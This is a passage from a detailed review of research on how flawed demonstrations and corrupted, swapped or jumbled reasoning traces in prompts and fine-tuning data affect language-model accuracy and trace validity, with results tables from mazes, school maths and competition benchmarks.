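However, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found that one kind of dependence on demonstrations grows with ability. They distinguished task recognition, in which the model identifies a task it already knows, from task learning, in which it learns a link between inputs and labels that it did not see in training. Recognition can work even when the labels are wrong. On classification tasks, recognition did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations, but learning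 improved with both. Flawed demonstrations may therefore mislead a larger model less on familiar tasks but more on unfamiliar ones.

The two abilities also seem to interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the abilities compete while a model is training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse learning from prompts.

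Nobody can measure a real model's prior odds, so supporters of the Bayesian account can choose odds after the fact to fit almost any result. For example, GPT-3.5 may have improved in base 9 because the examples taught it the method, or because it had seen a little base-9 arithmetic in training and the examples made that method more probable.

Language models may not be strictly Bayesian either. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, this means that if the learner adds its own guesses to the data, its predictions shouldn't drift on average. The equation can still help predict when bad prompts do harm, even if it doesn't describe what the model computes.

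### Copying and learning from the examples

A competing explanation is that demonstrations give the model a pattern to copy. Two results clearly support this. Text-davinci-002 wrote traces about cats and dogs after irrelevant demonstrations, and blank steps hurt performance.

Yang and colleagues found signs of both processes in the same traces. They gave Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models maths questions after demonstrations of other tasks, such as judging sentences about sport. The models still did maths, using reasoning learned in training, and some of these prompts worked nearly as well as maths demonstrations and much better than the step-by-step sentence alone. But the models also picked up some of their style from the demonstrations, including linking words such as "so" and "therefore".

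Unlike the irrelevant demonstrations of 2022, each of these mismatched demonstrations gave a sound answer to its own question. A model could learn from them to answer the question it was given, which it couldn't learn from a demonstration that paired a question about chocolates with a rationale about Patricia's hair.

The theory by Cui and colleagues covers the opposite extreme, where all the information about the task is in the examples. In their artificial problem with a hidden rule, *x*, *z* and *y* are the input, the intermediate value and the final value. The trained model's prediction has this form:

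predicted *y* = average over examples of *y*ᵢ × (*a* · *x*ᵢ · *x* + *b* · *z*ᵢ · *ẑ*)

Here *ẑ* is the model's own estimate of the intermediate value for the new question, and *a* and *b* are weights set in training. The prediction is an average of the examples' final values, with examples that resemble the new question counting for more. Random errors in the final values largely cancel out. Errors in the intermediate values enter the calculation twice, because the model uses those values both to estimate *ẑ* and to decide how much each example counts. In this theory, wrong steps are therefore more harmful than wrong answers.

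Training also keeps *b* below 1, so the model doesn't rely entirely on its own intermediate value. If that value is wrong, the original inputs partly correct for it. Models that use only the previous step can't make this correction, and Cui and colleagues proved that the lowest error these models can achieve is higher.

The theory is compatible with the Bayesian one. Every hidden rule is equally likely at the start, so the model has no strong prior to protect it from bad examples, whereas on GSM8K it does. The result also depends on the errors being random and independent, because averaging wouldn't remove the error if every final value were wrong in the same direction.

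Real models seem to learn some rules from examples without being able to state them. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine sets of puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples, such as how to turn one grid of symbols into another. The demonstrations contained inputs and outputs but no rationales. On average, models scored 5.1 points higher when they answered directly than when they wrote out their reasoning. In the two sets where the researchers varied the number of demonstrations, the gap widened as they added more.

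One cause was that the models were bad at putting the rule into words. In translations from an invented language, they could both find the rule and apply it on only 5.3 per cent of items, yet they answered 16.7 per cent correctly after writing out reasoning. Another cause was the distance between the examples and the answer. Accuracy generally fell even when the models recited Shakespeare's sonnets instead of reasoning before they answered. These results go against a pure elicitation account, because reasoning in steps made the models worse at a task they were partly learning from the prompt.

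### A scoring error and demonstrations full of XXX

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* traced part of the apparent benefit of demonstrations to a scoring error. Common evaluation software scored GSM8K by taking the last number in a reply as the answer. When models put the answer in a formatting box, as instructed, the software could mark a correct answer wrong. Demonstrations led models to end with a phrase like "So the answer is 39", which the software could read. With corrected scoring for every prompt, demonstrations mostly did no better than a plain instruction to reason step by step, and on harder problems they often did worse.

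In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), three demonstrations raised the score of a newer model, a small Gemma 4, from 67.7 to 77.9 per cent on competition maths. But the model often left out the required box around its answer. When a second model extracted the answers from the failed replies, Gemma scored 91.1 per cent without demonstrations. Demonstrations that seem to improve reasoning may therefore mostly improve formatting.

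In 2022, rationales more than tripled text-davinci-002's accuracy over standard prompting, and the scoring error doesn't account for that gain. The error does affect comparisons between demonstrations and a bare instruction, the comparisons that matter for newer models.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* also tested what happens when the demonstrations make little sense. One version replaced a random half of the words with "XXX", another shuffled all the words, and a third replaced every word. On Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, most of these changes barely lowered accuracy. The largest model sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced. Rationales written by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max usually beat the traditional ones but rarely beat using no demonstrations.

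Every prompt in these tests also contained the step-by-step instruction, so demonstrations were hardly needed to get the models to write out steps. The 2022 prompts for text-davinci-002 had no such instruction, so that model depended on the rationales for this. The paper suggests that newer models have also been trained on so much step-by-step reasoning that they no longer need examples of it in the prompt. Demonstrations still clearly helped some weaker models (Llama-3.2-1B and the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B), even with corrected scoring, but not Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-1.5B.

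The paper concludes that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations, but some of its own results count against this. Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without demonstrations and 182 with eight of them, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. The model always chose the most probable next word, so if it had ignored the demonstrations, it would have made the same errors both times. The demonstrations changed many of its answers without improving its accuracy overall. The paper's attention maps show a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, giving little weight to the demonstrations as it writes, but a small weight can still affect the output.

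### Long demonstrations and reasoning models

Demonstrations can considerably worsen the performance of models trained to reason at length. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models, with up to 32 billion weights. For each question, they added similar problems from a large collection to the prompt, along with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

On AIME 2025, a school maths contest, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points and three by 4 to 8. AIME has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the drop there is uncertain, but accuracy fell for all five models on both tests.

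Two of the models had learned to reason from R1's solutions, so the demonstrations were in the same style as their training data. If demonstrations in a prompt worked like further training, more of the same material shouldn't have made these models perform worse.

Wang, Liang and colleagues describe two ways the models went wrong. In one, a model sometimes treated the new question as the one in the demonstration and copied its steps. Their example is a question about arranging the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22. The demonstration split the same digits into two groups with sums near 18, and the model concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18. This conclusion is true, because the digits total 36 and no other split passes the test for divisibility by 11, but the model did not give that argument.

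In other cases the model failed to adapt a useful method. One question is about seating people in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The demonstration listed all adjacent pairs to forbid them. The model should have listed runs of three instead, but it forbade any two people from sitting together.

The demonstrations did contain useful information. In one remedy, the model compared the demonstration's problem with the new one, noted which methods carried over, and then solved the new problem without seeing the old solution. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34 to 48 per cent. A simpler remedy, removing the demonstration after the model had reasoned but before it wrote its answer, recovered part of the loss. This suggests that some of the harm happens after the reasoning is complete.

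Long demonstrations can help some models that don't already reason at length. When Yang and colleagues replaced short rationales with long ones written by reasoning models, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 26.8 to 46.2 per cent on GSM8K. The instruction-tuned version rose from 77.0 to 82.5 per cent with one set of long demonstrations but fell to 62.0 with another, when its own traces were nearly twice as long. These results fit the elicitation account, in which a long demonstration can bring out longer reasoning in a model that wouldn't otherwise produce it, but only distracts a model that already reasons at length.

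### How length does harm

A long prompt can make a model lose track of which question to answer. Zhang and colleagues gave Ministral-3-8B competition maths problems with demonstrations chosen either at random or for their similarity to the question. The similar demonstrations came from harder problems and had longer solutions. Prompt length is measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Demonstrations | Average prompt length | Accuracy (%) | Replies that gave a demonstration's answer (%) |
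|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.5 | |
| Three random | 3,859 | 68.1 | 15.1 |
| One similar | 3,807 | 68.5 | 14.9 |
| Three similar | 11,112 | 26.5 | 64.3 |

With three long demonstrations, the model's answer matched the answer in one of them almost two thirds of the time. This explains most of the fall in accuracy. The model may have correctly solved a demonstration problem instead of the one it was asked to solve, so these errors aren't failures of reasoning in the usual sense.

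To separate length from quality, Zhang and colleagues reworded 318 test problems and used each reworded version as the demonstration for its original. A single copy of the demonstration helped a great deal, because it showed the method the model needed. As they lengthened the prompt with more copies, accuracy rose at first but eventually fell below the level with no demonstration. The repeated text contained no errors and nothing irrelevant, so its length alone must have caused the drop. The Bayesian account doesn't predict this, because more copies of a good example should never make the right task less likely.

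Chung and colleagues nonetheless reported that reasoning models improve with up to 128 demonstrations, while ordinary models are erratic and often get worse. The improvement is less steady than that summary suggests. These are the scores for Qwen3-14B on two kinds of maths problem and on DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective stories:

| Test | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
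| Geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |

Most of the gain in maths appears in the last column, and the score on DetectiveQA fell. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, scored 76.0 per cent on geometry with 16 demonstrations and 75.8 with 128.

The results may conflict less with *From Harm to Help* than they seem to. Chung and colleagues mostly used the shorter solutions that came with the datasets, and didn't choose them for similarity. When they chose the most similar questions, accuracy on reasoning tasks was lower than with the most dissimilar ones or with no selection. Two questions can look alike but need different methods, so similarity may partly explain why R1's solutions were harmful. The scores above also start at 16 demonstrations, so they don't show whether 128 are better than none.

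Extra demonstrations didn't help GPT-5.2, but the order of the demonstrations still affected its score. With the same 16 geometry demonstrations, it scored 80.4 per cent when similar problems followed one another smoothly and 72.7 per cent when the order had abrupt jumps. In other models, random reordering made more difference to reasoning tasks as the number of demonstrations grew. The Bayesian account suggests that order should matter less as demonstrations are added, because a large body of evidence should point to the same task in any order.

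Flawed demonstrations sometimes worked better than correct ones in these tests. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-14B did better with rationales they had written themselves than with the datasets' correct solutions, even when all of their own had wrong final answers. Llama also did better with its own rationales than with those from the stronger Qwen model. Chung and colleagues think a model can follow its own style of reasoning more easily, and the advantage did shrink in stronger models. A solution with a wrong final answer can also be mostly sound. In Bayesian terms, a model's own writing is already likely under its usual way of solving problems, so even a wrong solution does little to shift the model away from that approach.

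## Training on corrupted reasoning traces

A model can write valid reasoning even when the reasoning in its prompt is bad, as text-davinci-002 mostly did after invalid rationales. Flaws in the training data are much harder to avoid copying, because fine-tuning makes every word of the training examples more probable, including the words of the trace. After thousands of examples with jumbled steps, the model writes jumbled steps too. If its answers are still right, they didn't depend on the written steps forming a sound argument.

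The training examples usually pair each question with its correct answer, which complicates the test because the model may learn to produce the answer without using the trace. The best baseline is therefore a model trained on the same questions and answers with no traces. The model's prior ability also matters. A capable model may already be able to solve the problems, as in the prompting experiments, while a model that starts from random weights has only the corrupted data to learn from.

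### Random digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a capable model that normally writes short solutions, on 4,618 long traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct answers. The traces contain the false starts and second thoughts typical of such models ("Wait", "Alternatively"), and a tidy solution follows each trace.

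They then trained the same model on corrupted versions of the traces. To corrupt the content, they used traces that ended in wrong answers, replaced some digits with random ones, or removed sentences containing words like "wait". To corrupt the structure, they cut each trace into steps, then deleted steps, shuffled them or replaced them with steps from other problems. The structural edits did not change the tidy solution. The table gives average scores on four sets of maths problems.

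| Training traces | Average score | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2 | 0% |
| Intact | 66.3 | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1 | 73% |
| Half of digits random | 64.2 | 83% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 64% |
| All digits random | 2.7 | Far below 0% |
| All "wait" sentences removed | 63.0 | 72% |
| A third of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 67% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 16% |
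| All steps deleted | 49.5 | −38% |
| All steps from other problems | 44.5 | −79% |

Li and colleagues report an average of 56.7 for the original model, but its four scores (84.8, 16.7, 67.5 and 47.6) average 54.2, the figure used in the table. With a baseline of 56.7, the shares would be 67 per cent for wrong answers and 55 per cent when 70 per cent of the digits are random.

Small differences in this table mean little. One of the four tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes its score by 3.3 points and the four-test average by 0.8. The model trained on wrong answers solved 9 of the 30 and the model trained on intact traces solved 12, which accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between their averages. Removing a fifth of the "wait" sentences lowered the average to 62.3, while removing all of them lowered it only to 63.0, a difference that is probably due to chance.

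Shuffling all the steps has too large and consistent an effect to dismiss in this way. It lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 89.2 to 81.8, below its score before training.

The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", rests on comparing random digits with shuffled steps, which aren't equivalent kinds of damage. If a random digit replaces 70 per cent of the digits, the right digit still appears in its place 37 per cent of the time (the 30 per cent left alone, plus a tenth of the rest by chance), and each wrong digit appears only 7 per cent of the time. A model that learns these proportions and writes the most likely digit will write the right one. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the model can't learn which is right. This may be why the score holds up at 70 per cent and collapses at 100. A fully random order of steps likewise has no most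 common version to learn. The fair comparison is therefore between all digits random and all steps shuffled, and in that comparison content matters far more.

The structural edits also change more than structure. Replacing the steps with ones from other problems makes them irrelevant to the problem being solved. Deleting every step from the training traces shortens the model's replies on MATH-500 from 3,550 tokens to about 480. Length alone could explain much of the resulting drop in performance, because fine-tuning the model on correct but short solutions from a public dataset lowered its average score to 43.8.

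Shuffling is the cleanest of the three, because it keeps the steps and the topic, and the model's replies got longer. More than 92 per cent of the replies began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider. Shuffled wording in prompts had also done more harm than invalid logic. The results therefore support a narrower version of the claim, that a capable model learning to write long traces needs examples with the steps in order but can learn despite many random errors in the numbers.

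### Traces that end in the wrong answer

A trace with a wrong answer can still contain mostly sound reasoning. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model attempt each training problem 64 times and sorted its solutions by whether the answer was right. They then trained smaller models on the correct solutions, the incorrect ones, or human-written solutions where these existed. The scores are percentages of test problems solved. Countdown asks for a way to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target.

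| Test | Model trained | Human-written | Model-written, right answers | Model-written, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | | 36 | 16 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | | 38 | 21 |

On GSM8K, traces with wrong answers were much better training material than correct human solutions, but the human solutions also differ in style. When Chandra and colleagues had the large Gemma model reword them without changing the reasoning, scores on MATH-500 rose from 17 to 20 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and from 30 to 37 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text resembling its own. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of correctness better, because the same model wrote both sets. Correctness made no difference on GSM8K,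 where each set had only 594 examples, but it roughly doubled the score on Countdown.

A right answer was also a poor guide to sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with right answers and ten with wrong answers from the large Gemma model. Six of the traces with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of these flawed traces, the model counts the ways a student can choose four courses. It counts some combinations twice and misses others, but still reaches the correct total of 9.

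To find out how much bad reasoning a model can tolerate, they had the large model write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that had right answers. Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH-500 fell steadily:

| Share of flawed solutions in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23 |
| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 75% | 12 |
| 100% | 8 |

The model had scored 12 per cent before any training, so learning only from flawed solutions made it worse. These are the highest test scores from each training run, which overstates all the results. With 500 questions, a gap of 2 points could be chance, but the overall decline is much larger.

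Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found a similar loss when they trained Gemma-3 4B on GSM8K. Replacing half of the traces with ones that led to wrong answers lowered the model's combined score on GSM8K and five related tests from 32.6 to 20.6 when the traces were short, and from 42.0 to 29.2 when they were longer. The model scored 7.2 with no traces, so it kept 53 per cent of the gain from short traces and 63 per cent of the gain from longer ones.

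Prasad and colleagues also measured how many weights had to be free to change before the model could reach a set accuracy on its training problems. When half of the short traces were wrong, the number rose from 4 million to 2.7 billion. They infer that the mixture of correct and wrong traces contains no single consistent pattern for the model to learn.

The loss is about four times as large as the one Li and colleagues found when every trace had a wrong answer. Li and colleagues' model was eight times as large and already good at maths, and its traces ran to thousands of tokens, so each error had more sound reasoning around it. Prasad and colleagues also mixed right and wrong traces, which may be harder to learn from than a uniform set. Comparing the two studies doesn't show which of these differences explains the larger loss.

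In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect when they filtered out wrong answers. A small reasoning model scored 50.0 per cent on AIME 2025 after training on all 1,000 of its own traces, but 43.3 per cent after training on only the 421 with right answers. This is weak evidence that wrong answers are useful, because the full set was more than twice as large and covered harder problems, and both kinds of training lowered the model's score from 73.3 per cent.

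Irrelevant steps do gradual damage even when all the real steps are present. Prasad and colleagues inserted steps from other problems into short, correct traces and tested Gemma-3 4B on GSM8K:

| Training traces | Accuracy (%) | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 0% |
| Filler text instead of reasoning | 16.5 | 3% |
| Short, intact | 59.0 | 100% |
| Two irrelevant steps added | 50.1 | 80% |
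| Four added | 41.3 | 60% |
| Eight added | 23.0 | 18% |

Adding eight irrelevant steps made the traces more than nine times their original length. Extra length alone was clearly not enough to help this model, and the result with filler text suggests the same.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

Natural-language reasoning is hard to check by machine, and a pretrained model may already know the task. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by training models from random weights to find paths through mazes. The models had about 380 million weights and the architecture of a small Qwen model. Each maze was a 30 by 30 grid with walls, and the answer was a path from start to goal.

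The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and scores each one by adding the number of steps from the start to the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest total, marks it as explored and adds its free neighbours to the list. Suppose the start is (1,3) and the goal is (2,5). The trace might begin like this:

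close 1 3 c0 c3  
create 1 4 c1 c2

The first line marks the start as explored, with 0 steps taken and a distance of 3 from the goal. The second adds the cell (1,4), which is 1 step from the start and 2 from the goal. Every line has an exact meaning, so a program can replay the search. The program rejects a trace that enters a wall, explores a cell it never added, fails to reach the goal, or produces a different path from the model's answer.

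Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among 500,000 training problems, so each maze kept its correct path but came with a search through an unrelated maze. A swapped trace looks normal but contains no information about the maze it is paired with.

The table shows the percentage of test mazes solved, with one column for each method used to generate them. Wilson, Kruskal and DFS mazes have no loops, while Drunkard and Searchformer mazes are cave-like and can have loops.

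| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer, correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer, swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The swapped models produced no valid traces. Yet on the kind of maze it had trained on, the swapped Wilson model's gain was 105 per cent of the gain from correct traces. The swapped Searchformer model beat its counterpart on every kind of maze, by more than 30 points on the two cave-like ones. With different random starting weights, those two gaps narrowed to about 22 points.

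The swapped traces must have helped in some way other than by describing the maze, perhaps by giving the model more computation before it had to choose a path. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise consistency, because swapping only some of the traces was worse than swapping all or none. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy was 64.7 per cent with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8 with half and 60.0 with three quarters, then rose again with all swapped. A model trained only on swapped traces can learn to ignore their content and find the path from the maze itself. A model trained on a mixture may learn to rely on the traces, even though many describe a different maze. The same problem could have affected Prasad and colleagues' half-wrong training sets.

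The benefit largely disappeared in a model that had already been through ordinary training. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the traces written out as English sentences:

| Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| None, only paths | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
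| Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Training on swapped traces mostly did no better than training on paths alone, and on Drunkard mazes it did 23 points worse. On DFS mazes, correct traces added 21 points, while swapped ones added nothing. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, which is true if the comparison is with the model before fine-tuning. They suggest that Qwen3 may have already learned to solve mazes and only needed to learn the answer format.

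### Swapped and jumbled traces in school maths

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap on word problems that a program can check. Two of them had also worked on the maze study. The problems come from iGSM, an artificial version of GSM8K that records how every quantity depends on the others.

One example asks how many organs a salt marsh has. Each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the gut). The number of manatees in the marsh is 3 more than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. All numbers wrap round at 23, so 21 + 18 is 16 instead of 39. The correct trace has five steps:

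1. Ilea per manatee = 18
2. Manatees in the marsh = 3 + 18 = 21
3. Glands per manatee = 21
4. Organs per manatee = 21 + 18 = 16
5. Organs in the marsh = 21 × 16 = 14

The checker tests whether each step uses the right quantities and correct arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models (124 million weights) from scratch on problems of up to 15 steps and tested them on problems of up to 23 steps.

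Besides swapping traces, the researchers jumbled the beginnings of some, replacing the first 10 per cent or more of a trace's sentences with one block of the same tokens in random order. The models learned to write a jumbled block followed by orderly steps, so none of their traces was valid. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 steps | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
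|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| First 10% jumbled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% jumbled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% jumbled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All jumbled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The model trained on swapped traces scored 82 per cent, below the 88 per cent of the model with no traces. Most of the problems in that column are also short. The swapped model solved nearly all problems of up to four steps, 82 per cent of those with seven, 37 per cent of those with ten and 20 per cent of those with fifteen. Always answering 0 would score about 15 per cent, because a single zero in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero, so the swapped model had learned almost nothing useful for long problems.

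Jumbling the first 10 per cent of sentences did not lower accuracy, even though no trace was valid. The edit always covered whole sentences, so it scrambled 21 per cent of the tokens. The first step can't depend on any other step, so it only repeats a number from the question, like the 18 ilea, which helps explain the result. The jumbled block also still contains the right values, and all the later steps are in order. Accuracy dropped when the jumbled part reached further into the calculation. On fifteen-step problems, the model kept 68 per cent of the gain over no traces when 30 per cent of the sentences were jumbled, and 25 per cent when half were jumbled.

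Two training runs on intact traces differed by ten points on the longest problems, so the slightly higher scores with 10 per cent jumbled are not a real advantage.

### Why swapped traces worked in mazes but not in maths

Models trained from scratch on swapped traces kept all of the gain in mazes but none of it in maths. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tests were hard in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes had a new layout but the same grid size, while the harder maths problems needed more calculations, each depending on earlier ones.

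Because a model does only a limited amount of computation per token, it has to write down the intermediate results of a long calculation and read them back. A trace about another problem has no place for those results, but on a short problem the model doesn't need to write them down. Consistent with this, the model trained without traces solved every problem of up to four steps but only about a quarter of those with fifteen. Blanking out one intermediate result in a prompt had also removed most of the rationale's benefit.

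Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. The model trained only on paths, without traces, solved just 10 per cent of the mazes. Irrelevant traces raised that to 83 per cent, whereas in maths they slightly lowered the score. One possible reason is length, since the maze traces often ran to thousands of tokens. Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier work in which meaningless filler helped a model solve a problem whose parts it could work on simultaneously, but couldn't replace reasoning that has to be done in sequence. A maze search may be easier to split up this way than a chain of sums. The model also writes the maze answer as a path, one cell at a time, while the maths answer is a single number.

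A better test would give the swapped maze model problems that need longer searches. Valmeekam and colleagues tested longer searches, but only with a model trained on correct traces. If the explanation based on difficulty is right, the swapped model's accuracy should fall faster as the searches get longer.

### Invalid traces after clean training

Models can produce invalid traces even when all their training traces were valid. Puduppully and colleagues checked every trace from the model trained on intact ones:

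| | 15 steps | 20 steps | 23 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| With an invalid trace | 20 | 256 | 750 |
| Share invalid | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

At 23 steps, about half of these 750 traces had mistakes visible in the trace, and most of those were too garbled for the program to read. The other half had correct arithmetic and proper formatting, and the mistake could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. Usually, a step had used the wrong quantity. The answer was often still correct because the wrong quantity happened to have the same value as the right one (234 cases) or because the model later multiplied the error by zero (119 cases). These coincidences must be more common when there are only 23 possible numbers, so the rate in ordinary maths could well be lower.

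A valid trace was still a useful sign of a correct answer. On the 23-step problems, 94 per cent of answers after a valid trace were correct, compared with 32 per cent after an invalid one. An answer can be wrong after a valid trace because the checker doesn't test whether a step should add or multiply. As the problems got harder, a correct answer became a much less reliable sign of a valid trace. Training the model for twice as long barely changed this.

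The same thing happened in the mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 correct traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 88 per cent of its correct paths came with a valid trace. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the model solved only 16 per cent, and 52 per cent of its correct paths came with a valid trace. Trace length was also an unreliable sign of how much work the model was doing. For a model trained on Wilson mazes, the rank correlation between trace length and the length of search needed was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on Searchformer mazes.

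Behaviour that looks like planning can come from the training data. Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities a question needs, and took this as a sign of planning, but the training traces had also included only those quantities. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid traces that computed every quantity in the problem. On fifteen-step problems, 40 per cent of the traces this model produced contained no unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9 per cent after normal training.

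When the normally trained model was asked about a different quantity in the same problem, the share of its correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent on 20-step problems. In problems with more surplus information, it rose from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent. Nearly all the unnecessary steps led towards the quantity in the original question. The model still left out most of what it didn't need, but it partly followed a pattern from training, where the question had always asked for the last quantity in the chain.

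### Reinforcement learning after corrupted training

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In the version used in the next two experiments, the model attempts each question several times, a program rewards correct answers regardless of the reasoning, and training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded attempts more likely.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested whether reinforcement learning could repair the effects of bad training traces. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training described so far.) They used GSM8K and OLMo-2-1B, a model with one billion weights. They read 601 of the model's failed attempts and identified six common kinds of error, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. They then planted these errors in correct solutions and recalculated everything that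 followed.

They varied the kind of error, its position, the share of examples affected, and whether the steps, the answer or both were wrong. This gave 360 corrupted training sets and one intact set. Their main score counts a question as solved if either of two attempts is right.

Fine-tuning on intact solutions gave a score of 43.6 per cent, but the average fell to 13.8 per cent when every example was corrupted. Correct steps followed by a wrong answer did the most harm, and wrong steps followed by the right answer did the least. Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last.

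After reinforcement learning, nearly all of these differences disappeared. The model that started from intact solutions scored 60.7 per cent, and the worst of the other 360 scored only 1.8 points lower, although at least one of them had scored almost zero beforehand. A model's score after fine-tuning did not predict its score after reinforcement learning.

An even simpler kind of fine-tuning worked better:

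| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Final score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0 |
| Thousands of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7 |
| Eight false sums | 69.3 |

The false sums were three-line examples with random numbers, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. They suggest that too much training on detailed solutions may limit the range of methods the model then tries.

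Some of the improvement from training on false sums may only be better formatting. The marking program accepted answers only in an exact layout, and without fine-tuning the model formatted its traces badly. When the model had 32 attempts at each question, reinforcement learning alone reached 80.1 per cent, and the other methods were less than 10 points ahead. The model could apparently solve many of the problems, but did so unreliably or in the wrong layout.

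The experiment also doesn't show that the final models reached their answers through bad reasoning. Misra and colleagues scored only the answers, and the models may have unlearned the planted errors during reinforcement learning, which used correct answers to more than 7,000 questions.

In the mazes, where Valmeekam and colleagues could check the traces, they did not. The table shows results for mazes of the same kind as the training mazes, before and after reinforcement learning. Validity is the percentage of correct paths that came with a valid trace.

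| Training mazes and traces | Solved before (%) | Solved after (%) | Validity before (%) | Validity after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| Wilson, swapped | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Searchformer, correct | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| Searchformer, swapped | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the models trained on swapped traces became almost perfect but still never wrote a valid trace. The Searchformer model trained on correct traces solved many more mazes, but its traces became much less reliable. The researchers argue more generally that people should not read such traces as thoughts. The result supports a narrower claim, that a reward for correct answers preserves valid traces only if the model needs them to find the answer, which it didn't in these mazes. Fifteen-step maths problems, where swapped traces failed, would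 be a harder test, but Puduppully and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on them.

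## Corrupting the trace the model answers from

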